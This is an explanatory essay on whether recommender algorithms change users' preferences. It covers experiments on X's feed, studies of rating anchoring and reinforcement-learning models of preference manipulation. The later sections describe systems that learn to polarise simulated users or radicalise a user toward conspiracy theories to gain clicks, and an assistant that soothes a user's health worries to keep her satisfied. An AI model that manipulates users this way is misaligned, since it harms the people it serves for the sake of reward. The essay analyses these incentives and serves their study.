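|---|---|---|
| **Engagement with X** | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| **Conservative policy priorities** | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| **Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable** | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| **Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine** | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| **All policy and news opinions combined** | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| **Partisanship and affective polarisation** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

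Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how satisfied they were with their lives, or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

The effects on opinion are small by the usual standards. People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the estimate. Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the effect.

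The direction of the change matches what the algorithm showed people. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share differed less, at 32.0 and 33.0 per cent. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed but 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, where posts from political activists replaced some of them.

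These findings do not show that X wanted to make its users more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may simply have favoured popular posts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says the change in opinion may be a by-product of competition for attention, which could push users in a different direction in another country.

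### Why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. They examined the accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the experiment. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news organisations. Switching the algorithm off did not change the types of account people followed.

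People who switch off the algorithm would still see many posts from accounts it led them to follow, because the chronological feed is built from the accounts they follow. The researchers examined the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. The estimate is imprecise because only 599 people ran the extension at the end.

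The researchers did not directly observe anyone switching the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns in the table describe different people, and those who began on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on these traits did not change the results, but people who dislike having a company choose their posts may differ in other ways that the surveys did not measure.

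Another, simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that people may keep opinions they have already formed, whoever they follow. After seven weeks, those who had switched the algorithm on scored 42.5 per cent on the measure of Republican priorities, close to the 43 to 44 per cent among people who had started with the algorithm. Those who had stayed on the chronological feed scored 37.8 per cent. This pattern would make sense if the algorithm moved opinions within a few weeks and the opinions then lasted. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the new follows from some accounts and see whether opinions moved back.

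Opinions and follows are also imperfect evidence about preferences. A view about the war in Ukraine combines values with beliefs about the war, so new claims can change a person's view without changing what they want. Policy priorities are closer to preferences, but they also depend on beliefs, such as how common crime is. People may follow an activist because they agree, are curious or enjoy being annoyed. A direct test would be to show people the same posts before and after the experiment and ask how much they want to see each one. Milli and colleagues asked users a similar question in their audit of Twitter, but only once, so the audit could not measure change in users' answers.

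### Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram

A large experiment during the 2020 US election had seemed to show that feed algorithms have little effect on attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Over three months, though, the researchers found no significant change in users' political knowledge, issue polarisation or affective polarisation.

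The experiment on X is consistent with this. Guess and colleagues only switched Facebook's algorithm off, and switching the algorithm off on X had no effect on political attitudes either. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarisation. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced which pages and groups people joined, they would have kept those pages and groups when they moved to the chronological feed. This remains a conjecture, because the Facebook experiment did not include people who were new to the algorithm.

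Timing may also matter. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed and finds that it raises engagement in about a third of months and lowers it in the others. A seven-week experiment could therefore get a different result in a different season.

Rankings designed to change how people feel about the opposing political party can do so. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report an experiment with 9,386 people who installed a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One version moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another added news from reliable sources with varied politics. On average, the five versions narrowed the gap between how warmly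 participants felt toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. This effect is small, but the gap had grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so many participants presumably still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

### Ratings that follow the recommendation

Anchoring is easier to study because researchers can make up the recommendation. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) describes three laboratory experiments. In one, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Before watching, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5, and others read that it had predicted 4.5. The first group gave it 2.78 on average and the second 3.48,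 while people who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

Other participants saw the prediction only after watching the episode, and the gap was nearly as large, at 2.88 against 3.43. Because the episode was already over, the prediction must have changed the judgement they formed afterwards, or the number they chose to express it, rather than how much they laughed. Trust also mattered. When the researchers described the system as an early version still being tested, the gap shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant.

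Another of the experiments used a real recommender system and shifted its predictions up or down by 1.5 stars. Participants shown the raised predictions gave ratings 0.52 stars higher than those shown the lowered ones, about a sixth of a star for each star of difference in the prediction. Unaltered predictions did not change ratings on average.

An effect of this size would distort the data that recommenders learn from. Suppose a viewer would rate a show 3, but the system predicts 4. If the prediction pulls the rating one-sixth of the way toward it, the viewer gives the show about 3.17. The system's error then appears to be about 0.83 instead of 1, which makes the system look more accurate than it is. It also records 3.17 as the viewer's taste.

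Anchoring can affect spending too. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports experiments in which randomly assigned recommendations changed how much participants would pay for digital songs. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management, each extra star raised the amount by 10 to 15 per cent. A listener who would pay £1 for a song that costs 80p gets a consumer surplus of 20p. If a randomly assigned extra star raised what the listener would pay to between £1.10 and £1.15, the measured surplus would rise to between 30p and 35p, even though the song is the same.

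Whether the prediction changed viewers' preferences depends on whether they already had a definite opinion of the sitcom. If they did, the prediction led them to misreport it. If they formed an opinion only when asked, as some researchers think people often do, the prediction helped create the only preference they had. The experiments cannot distinguish between these cases. They also measured judgements made within minutes of the recommendation, so they do not show that anchoring has a lasting effect on taste.

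### Recommendations as a reference point

A recommendation can also affect a choice by making the alternatives riskier. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who loses more from a mistake if it went against the algorithm's advice. Their examples are doctors and judges, who may fear being blamed for such mistakes.

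Consider a doctor who can order a test or skip it. A needless test costs 1 and a missed illness costs 4. (The figures are invented.) The doctor should skip the test if the chance of illness is no more than:

1 / (1 + 4) = 20 per cent

Now suppose that an algorithm recommends the test, and that missing an illness after ignoring this advice would cost the doctor a further 5 in blame. The threshold falls to:

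1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10 per cent

If the doctor puts the risk at 15 per cent after seeing the advice, skipping the test is still better for the patient, but the doctor orders it. The algorithm has both informed the doctor's estimate of the risk and lowered the threshold for ordering the test. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the lower threshold can do so much harm that giving no recommendation would have been better. This could not happen if people responded only to the information and interpreted it correctly.

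McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can also produce this extra loss when people treat the recommended option as the normal one. This explanation doesn't require a formal penalty such as an investigation, so it could apply to entertainment. Someone who turns down the film at the top of the list and picks a dull one may be more annoyed than if the list had never appeared. In a service's logs, that person's reluctance to depart from the list would look like a taste for whatever comes first. The model shows how this could happen, but it is not evidence that it does happen in entertainment.

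### Learning about films and getting used to music

An experiment on MovieLens, the film-rating website, provides evidence that users learn from recommendations. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, randomised which films the site recommended to each user and asked users what they believed about films they had not seen. The recommendations increased viewing by more than awareness of the films alone would explain. They also changed users' beliefs about the films and reduced their uncertainty, and these beliefs helped to explain what users watched.

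This suggests that fixed tastes and better information can explain much of what recommenders do. It does not rule out anchoring, since a recommendation that raises someone's expectations of a film may be informing them or just pulling their judgement upwards. It informs them if it is a good guide to how much they will enjoy the film.

The closest evidence to the jazz example comes from *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022). The researchers followed 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal who neither knew nor particularly liked electronic music. After four weeks of ordinary listening, participants received a mix of electronic music every weekday for another four weeks. One group's mixes were much more varied than the other's. The researchers then sent no mixes for four weeks before running a final survey. Participants became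 more open to listening to electronic music, and both their positive and negative associations with it weakened.

However, everyone in the study received electronic music, so the random assignment shows the effect of variety but not of exposure, which would require a comparison group without recommendations. Participants were also paid, and answering weekly questions about the genre during the exposure period might itself have made them more curious. Their greater openness could reflect learning, habit or a changed outlook. The weakening of stereotypes points towards a changed outlook, but it could also come from learning what the music is really like.

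### How short tests can bury music that people would learn to like

If some tastes take time to develop, a recommender may never detect them. Knight's model assumes that enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and later falls as people tire of it. The table shows an invented example of a listener who is new to jazz and whose enjoyment of pop is steady at 5 a month.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
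|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jazz, this month** | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| **Jazz, total so far** | 2 | 6 | 13 | 21 | 29 | 36 |
| **Pop, total so far** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months. A one-month trial of jazz looks like a clear failure here, and the total is still behind after three months, coming out ahead only in the fourth. Knight calls this problem myopia. It can affect even a platform that fully understands how tastes develop, if it cares only about results within the test period.

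A platform that treats tastes as fixed makes a different mistake. It sees the 2 from the first month, concludes that the listener dislikes jazz, and stops playing it, so no later data contradict this conclusion. Meanwhile, its predictions about pop are excellent. Knight describes the outcome as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which predictions are accurate as long as the platform keeps behaving the same way. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the listener is getting the best music for them.

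Overexposure can mislead the platform in a similar way. Suppose a favourite song is worth 9 when fresh but falls to 4 after constant repetition, while a mediocre song is always worth 4. The platform plays the favourite until it is no better than the mediocre song, then alternates between them. It never discovers that a rest would restore the favourite to 9.

In the model, a less accurate recommender can be better for listeners. Moderate errors give listeners a break from overplayed songs and repeated exposure to unfamiliar styles, though too much randomness makes the recommendations useless. Ordinary exploration might not achieve this, because a brief trial can discover a taste that already exists, but the service will record a failure if the taste would take three months to develop.

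Knight illustrates the argument with hip-hop, which began in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the best-selling genre in the United States. An algorithm in 1978 might have tested it on disco fans and dropped it. The example is plausible but speculative. Hip-hop's slow rise may owe as much to younger listeners who grew up with it as to older ones who learned to like it, and many radio stations rejected it without any algorithm. The rest of the support for the argument comes from mathematics and simulations. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, notes that the research involved no human participants and that a real test might take years.

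Other models make different assumptions about familiarity. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, users' preferences move towards whatever the system recommends, and nobody gets bored. In another invented example, taste runs from 0 for pop to 1 for jazz, and two listeners start at 0.4 and 0.6. Each month, their tastes move a tenth of the way towards the average of what they hear. If the service plays only pop to the first and only jazz to the second, they reach about 0.11 and 0.89 after a year. If it plays each of them the other genre a quarter of the time, they reach about 0.29 and 0.71. Lankireddy and colleagues likewise find that algorithms which explore less can polarise users' tastes.

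After their feed narrows, the pop listener in Lankireddy and colleagues' model becomes steadily fonder of pop, whereas in Knight's model they eventually get sick of it. When someone leaves a service out of boredom, their departure is at least a signal that something is wrong, but the service gets no such signal from someone whose taste has narrowed to match the feed.

### What remains hard to identify

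The definition of endogenous preferences requires information to stay the same, which makes it hard to apply to music. Playing a song is the only way to show somebody exactly how it sounds, and hearing it may also build a taste for it. A long break from listening would help to separate knowledge from taste, since knowledge should outlast a habit that needs regular practice. But people forget what they have heard, and some acquired tastes may never fade.

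A better experiment would combine several of the tests described above. Researchers could ask a group of pop listeners how much they expected to like jazz, then play it to a random half of them. Everyone would rate the same songs before the experiment, at the end and after some months without jazz, with names and predicted ratings hidden to limit anchoring. Removing new follows from some accounts would isolate the effect of those follows. If Knight is right about how slowly tastes develop, the experiment would have to last years.

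It would also be hard to find people whose tastes no recommender has shaped. The algorithmic feed was the default on X, so most of those who began the 2023 experiment on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before. Switching them to it may have renewed an old influence rather than introduced a new one, and the effect on someone who had never used it could be larger or smaller.

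Experiments on individuals also don't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Writers and musicians would adapt to the new ranking, and users would influence one another. Partly for these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* found in a simulation that a chronological feed consistently made the debate as a whole less segregated, which the researchers could see only by studying the whole system. A taste that spreads through an entire audience is even harder to trace to the recommender, because no unaffected group remains for comparison.

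## Why long-run optimisation rewards changing users' preferences

If recommendations can change what people want, a system that maximises future engagement may get more engagement by changing it. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because the service has more content for them or because people who hold them click more often. A system that compares strategies by the total clicks they bring will favour one that moves users towards such tastes, even if its designers neither intended nor foresaw this.

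The usual method for maximising future engagement is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which sequence of actions earns the largest total reward. For a recommender, the actions are recommendations and the reward is typically clicks, viewing time or return visits. The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. A system with a horizon of one step is called myopic because it optimises only for the user's response to the next recommendation.

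### A reward function that can change

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed rule for scoring outcomes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- the external state s, such as what is on the screen
- the person's cognitive state θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate things
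- the actions a that the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next s and θ after an action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

The same recommendation can score well under one θ and badly under another, so the total depends on whose evaluation counts. A recommender that learns from clicks has already settled this implicitly, because each click reflects the preferences the user has at that moment. It maximises what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, where θₜ is the user's cognitive state at step t:

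total reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

Their main example is a user called Bob, whom the system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob originally values each exposure at −100 and each step without one at 10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100 and each step without one at −100. If the exposures stop, his original preferences return.

| Horizon | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
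|---|---|---|
| **1 step** | 10 | −100 |
| **2 steps** | 20 | 0 |
| **3 steps** | 30 | 100 |
| **10 steps** | 100 | 800 |

The system's best strategy for any horizon longer than two steps is to expose Bob immediately and keep exposing him. Ten exposures are worth −1,000 according to Bob's original preferences.

Philosophers dispute whether a gain to the later Bob can cancel a loss to the earlier one. A service that adds up clicks automatically offsets one against the other, because it gives a click the same weight whenever it comes.

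Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, a permanent change from one to the other and no randomness. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, then with a long enough horizon every optimal strategy makes the change. The system gives up some reward, C, once to change the person and then earns an extra g at every later step, so it comes out ahead after C/g steps.

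### How far ahead the system looks

A system with a horizon of one or two steps would not change Bob's preferences. In practice, many systems have no fixed cut-off but discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. In Bob's case, exposure becomes the better strategy once γ exceeds 0.55. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) cites an experimental news recommender with a γ of 0.4 and a product recommender with a γ of 0.9. With these values, only the product recommender would expose Bob.

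A short horizon also limits what a system can learn to do. If it takes twenty recommendations to change someone's taste, a system that adds up rewards over only five never gets a total that covers a complete attempt and its result.

But some kinds of influence increase clicks immediately. In an invented example, an honest headline gets 10 clicks a day from a group of readers. Clickbait gets 12 on the first day, but the disappointed readers then give only 6 a day, whatever the service shows them. A myopic system chooses clickbait because it gets more clicks on the first day. A system that optimises over two days starts with the honest headline, because showing it on both days gets 20 clicks, while starting with clickbait gets 18. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could reward slower kinds of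 influence, such as building a compulsive habit over weeks.

A myopic system can also change tastes as a side effect, as the algorithm in Lankireddy and colleagues' model does. Shortening the horizon removes the reward for shaping a user's future tastes, but it does not prevent changes that the best immediate recommendation happens to cause.

A company can bring back a long horizon without noticing. Suppose its engineers build ten myopic recommenders, test each for three months and keep the one with the highest retention. This selection favours any recommender that happens to move users towards tastes that keep them on the service, even though none of the ten plans ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) warns that changing how a system is trained can expose previously hidden incentives. The safeguard it proposes worked in simple tests but not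 very well in experiments with content recommendation.

### Simulated users

Researchers have used simulated users, whose preferences can be observed directly, to test whether learning algorithms respond to this incentive. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents each user's preference as a direction on a circle. All the users start near the same point, and they choose less randomly if their preferences move towards either of two other points. Predictable users are easier to satisfy, so a recommender can gain by moving them there. The users' preferences change according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, in which people tend to adopt preferences that suit what they expect to be offered.

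The researchers trained a myopic recommender and one with a long horizon, then scored the items that users chose in three ways.

| Preferences used to score the items | Myopic | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Those the user had at the time** | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| **Those the user started with** | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| **Those the user would have developed with random recommendations** | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system does better on the only measure a real platform could observe and worse on the other two. It drove most users' preferences into one small region. The myopic system moved them in the same direction, but less strongly.

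Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call tampering "learnable" if a recommender system can raise its expected reward by changing users' interests. They say the system "exploits" tampering if it has learned to make at least one recommendation that it would not have made if recommendations had no effect on users' interests.

In the simulation, a recommender chose 30 political articles for each user from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The five kinds of user differed in how likely they were to click on each source. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on their own side's articles,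 up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

The algorithm learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing and right-wing users. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing ones. For right-wing users, it followed the same phases but swapped the left-wing and right-wing articles. It gave centrists centrist articles, since it could not polarise them.

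A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. If the strong left user's preferences didn't change, thirty left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. Suppose instead that showing ten right-wing articles first is enough to raise the user's chance of clicking to the maximum. On average, those ten would get 1 click and the next twenty would get 15, for a total of 16.

However, a simple rule earned about as much in the simulation by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to the source with the best record. The algorithm's strategy therefore had little advantage over the rule, but the algorithm learned much the same strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

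Both studies set up their simulations so that the recommender could gain by changing its users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) say that they chose their setting so that a long-horizon system would act on this incentive, and that this won't happen in every real setting. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarising effect on research about exposure to opposing views on social media, but greatly simplified it. The simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms can find ways to gain from changing users when such ways exist, but not how often they exist with real users.

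### When changing tastes is profitable

Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that unwanted influence is hard to avoid even for designers who care only about users, and that commercial pressure adds to the concern. If a platform earns more from some items than others, it can gain by shifting users' tastes towards the more profitable ones, even when engagement stays the same.

Suppose a music service could save £1 a month in royalties by playing a listener a cheaper catalogue. The listener likes it less, and would need a £6 monthly discount to accept it. If tastes are fixed, the switch loses the service £5 every month, so it has no reason to steer the listener towards the cheaper music. Now suppose that after one month the listener likes the cheaper music just as much as the old. The service can end the discount, so it loses £5 once and then gains £1 a month. It breaks even after five more months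 and is £6 ahead at the end of a year, so the change in the listener's taste has made the switch profitable.

The profit depends on how long the listener stays. If r is the chance that they stay from one month to the next, the expected later gain is r/(1 − r) pounds. This exceeds £5 only if r is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. At 95 per cent, the later gain is £19, for a net profit of £14. The platform therefore gains most from changing the tastes of the users who are most likely to stay, provided that the first month doesn't drive them away. If tastes were fixed, the risk of losing these valuable users would be a reason not to steer them.

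The cheaper catalogue is worth £6 a month less to the listener, judged by their original taste. That adds up to a £66 loss over the rest of the year after the discount ends, compared with the service's gain of £6, but there is no loss if we judge by the listener's later taste.

A satisfaction survey would probably miss the change. The listener might sincerely rate the service 8 out of 10 both before the change and a year later. A survey in the first month could catch a dip, but the service might attribute it to temporary early problems.

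This can happen without anyone at the service planning it. Some listeners will drift towards the cheaper catalogue by chance and become more profitable. A system that maximises profit over a year could learn from records of those listeners to encourage the same drift in others.

### What deployed systems can find

The argument involves three separate claims: that the incentive exists in a model, that deployed systems can find strategies that exploit it, and that they do so. The mathematics establishes the first claim, given its assumptions. The assumption that most needs evidence is that recommendations can change tastes without the platform giving up more than it gains. The experiments on X's feed and on electronic music offer some support for this, but neither measured what such a change would be worth to a platform.

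Whether deployed systems can find these strategies depends partly on whether they optimise for future outcomes, and some now do. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a system that maximises engagement over a whole session. In a test involving 40 million users of a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent compared with a system that optimised one step at a time. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that optimises for the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator. The live-streaming service Kwai used it for more than 20 million people from July to October 2024, with the explicit aim of raising platform revenue. In a later test on the short-video app Kuaishou, it raised weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

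Pinterest, where users save images called Pins, would ideally reward recommendations for bringing people back. But Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return visits are infrequent and come late, and that it is hard to tell which earlier recommendation led to them. The company therefore uses signals that appear sooner. One comes from what its engineers call a "rabbit hole", in which a user opens a Pin and then moves through a series of related ones. The original Pin gets credit for what the user saves or downloads along the way, with less credit for later actions.

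The new rewards improved both engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search and notifications. A Pin earns the same credit whether it leads someone with an existing interest in pottery to twenty useful images or creates an interest in pottery where there was none.

Spotify's podcast recommender looks furthest ahead. Maystre and colleagues describe how it scores a show that the listener has never tried:

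score = chance of trying it × (1 + expected days of listening over the next 60)

Suppose a listener has a 10 per cent chance of trying a comedy show and would then return on 2 more days, and a 6 per cent chance of trying a history series and would then return on 9 more. Counting the first day, the expected days of listening are 0.3 for the comedy and 0.6 for the history series. A system that ranks shows by this measure therefore recommends the history series, although the listener is less likely to try it. In one test, this method increased listening from recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days, compared with a system that considered only the chance of trying a show.

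All the shows in that test were original and exclusive to Spotify, so the company had a commercial interest in the habits listeners formed. But the comparison group received recommendations from the same list. The 81 per cent therefore measures the benefit of choosing shows that people stick with, not the effect of favouring Spotify's own shows.

The design also restricts the strategies that the system can find, because it assumes that recommending one show has no effect on later listening to any other. The system can learn that a history series is habit-forming, but it can't learn to recommend one show in order to make a listener like another. It therefore couldn't find a strategy like the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

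Maystre and colleagues made such assumptions because the data are so noisy. They compare measuring how one recommendation affects months of listening to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. In their tests, the assumptions reduced the data required by a factor of up to 120,000. A general-purpose system without such assumptions could in principle discover a plan to change someone's taste over several months, but it would need a huge amount of data.

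Simulators can limit a system in a similar way. Companies often train reinforcement learning systems on simulated users. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) notes that these simulators often simplify how recommendations affect people. If simulated users' tastes never change, the system cannot learn to change tastes to increase its reward. It may still change real users' tastes by accident, and its designers could not have seen this in the simulation.

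Deployed systems can find recommendations that build habits over a session or over two months. It is uncertain whether they can find a longer strategy that makes users worse off as judged by their original preferences, and this probably depends on the system's design.

### Whether they do it

The evidence that deployed systems exploit this incentive is much weaker. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) still considered it an open question whether real systems learn harmful long-term strategies. The newer results from Pinterest, Kwai and the others don't answer that question, because they measure engagement, revenue and return visits, which would rise whether the system served existing tastes better or created new ones that were more convenient for the platform.

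A recent field experiment shows how hard it is to tell the difference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a large short-video platform that was meant to reduce late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent. Their use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

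Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed a taste the recommender had missed. The recommender had rarely shown some users videos related to celebrities, so it had little evidence that they would like them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system kept recommending similar videos afterwards. The researchers support this explanation with changes in what the feeds contained and differences between users who had previously seen more of this content and those who had seen less.

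This evidence helps to show that the algorithm adapted, and that the effect was not just novelty or persuasion. It is less useful for deciding whether users already had the taste. If a week of celebrity videos had created a new taste, users would also have responded to the videos, and the algorithm would have learned to show more of them. The case shows that a deployed system can turn a brief change in what people see into a lasting change in what they do, against the stated aim of the company running it. It is not an example of a system that planned to change its users, because the recommender did not devise the campaign.

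A direct test would randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-horizon recommender for several months and ask them to rate the same items before and after. If the long-horizon group's ratings shifted more in favour of items that are easy to recommend, or that earn the platform more, that would be evidence that the recommender had exploited the incentive to change preferences. Platforms already randomly assign users whenever they test a new recommender, so they would mainly need to add the ratings.

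## Which preferences should count when preferences change

If such a test showed that a recommender had changed its users' tastes, the platform still would not know whether it had harmed them. Users can rank the same two feeds in opposite orders before and after the change, and both rankings may be sincere and well informed.

### Two feeds, opposite verdicts

Suppose a music service can offer a listener one of two feeds. Feed S leaves the listener's tastes alone, while feed N changes them within a month. The invented figures below show what a month with each feed is worth. The listener knows what both feeds contain, so feed N changes their tastes and not their information.

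| | Feed S | Feed N |
|---|---|---|
| **By the old tastes** | 10 | 4 |
| **By the new tastes** | 5 | 12 |

S scores 10 and N scores 4 by the old tastes, so S is better. But if we judge each feed by the tastes it produces, S scores 10 and N scores 12, so N is better. If a feed must be better by both sets of tastes, we can't say which is better.

A weighted sum always gives an answer. If the old tastes get a weight of w and the new ones 1 − w, the scores are:

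S = 10w + 5(1 − w)

N = 4w + 12(1 − w)

S scores higher than N only if w is more than 7/13, or about 54 per cent. With equal weights, N scores 8 and S scores 7.5.

Adding the scores makes sense only if a point on the old scale is worth the same as a point on the new one. If the listener has merely started scoring more generously, and we should halve the new figures to correct for it, S needs a weight of only 37 per cent to win. If we should double them, it needs 70 per cent. The comparison of 12 with 10 has the same weakness, because halving the new figures would cut N's score from 12 to 6. Asking what the listener would pay for each feed provides a common unit, but only if a pound matters as much to them after the change as before.

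The weights are also hard to choose. We could weight each set of tastes by how long the listener has it, but then the faster the service changed the old tastes, the less they would count.

### Judging by initial preferences

The argument for using people's initial preferences is that a platform should not be able to create the standard that others use to judge it. By this criterion, N makes the listener worse off by 6 a month, whatever they say about it later. The criterion gives sensible results when a service cultivates a taste for background music because the royalties are low, or when a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also requires only one scale for measuring welfare.

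Satisfying people's initial preferences works badly when they have good reasons to change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants and then keeps trying to satisfy it. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, although Charlie might otherwise have come to question them. This is known as lock-in. Retraining the chatbot on Charlie's latest answers may not help, because by then Charlie may sincerely want that encouragement.

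Lock-in would also affect the listener in the earlier example who slowly comes to enjoy jazz. By the listener's initial tastes, every month of jazz is worth 2 and every month of pop is worth 5, so the service would never play jazz, even though the listener would enjoy it more in the long run.

Using initial preferences as the standard also requires deciding which point in time counts as "initial". A service that has spent a year encouraging a taste for cheap music could propose its users' current preferences as the standard, and it would score well. People who have used recommenders since childhood may have no earlier adult tastes to go back to.

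### Judging by resulting preferences

Judging a change in preferences by the preferences that result has some advantages. People often understand an experience better once they have had it, and they have to live with the tastes they end up with. Someone who hated piano lessons at eight may be very glad of them at thirty. By this standard, a teacher, or a recommender that introduces people to difficult music, can get credit for this kind of change.

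But judging feeds by the resulting tastes also rewards a platform for lowering its users' standards, as well as for offering better music. Suppose a third feed makes the listener so undemanding that a month of any music is worth 13 to them. This feed beats both S and N, even if it plays the same ten songs every day.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant maximises her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. Given her final preferences, she approves of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it at the start.

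### Requiring both selves to agree

We could avoid choosing between the listener's old and new selves by saying that one feed is better than another only if both selves prefer it. Economists call this the multi-self Pareto criterion. It does not require measuring both selves' welfare on a common scale, and it does not count a change as an improvement if one self gains at the other's expense. Its weakness is that each self has a veto, even a self that a platform created for its own profit.

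Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reach a similar criterion without assuming that people have several selves. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and an "ancillary condition", d. This is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that the analyst does not count as part of the options themselves. Examples include the time of the choice, the order of a list, and which option is the default. The analyst then decides which choice situations are relevant to welfare. Option x is unambiguously chosen over option y, written x P* y, if:

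in every relevant situation (X, d) where x and y are both available, the person never chooses y.

For example, if a cafeteria customer takes chocolate or a banana depending on which comes first, neither is unambiguously better. If the customer never takes liquorice when chocolate is available, whichever comes first, chocolate is better than liquorice.

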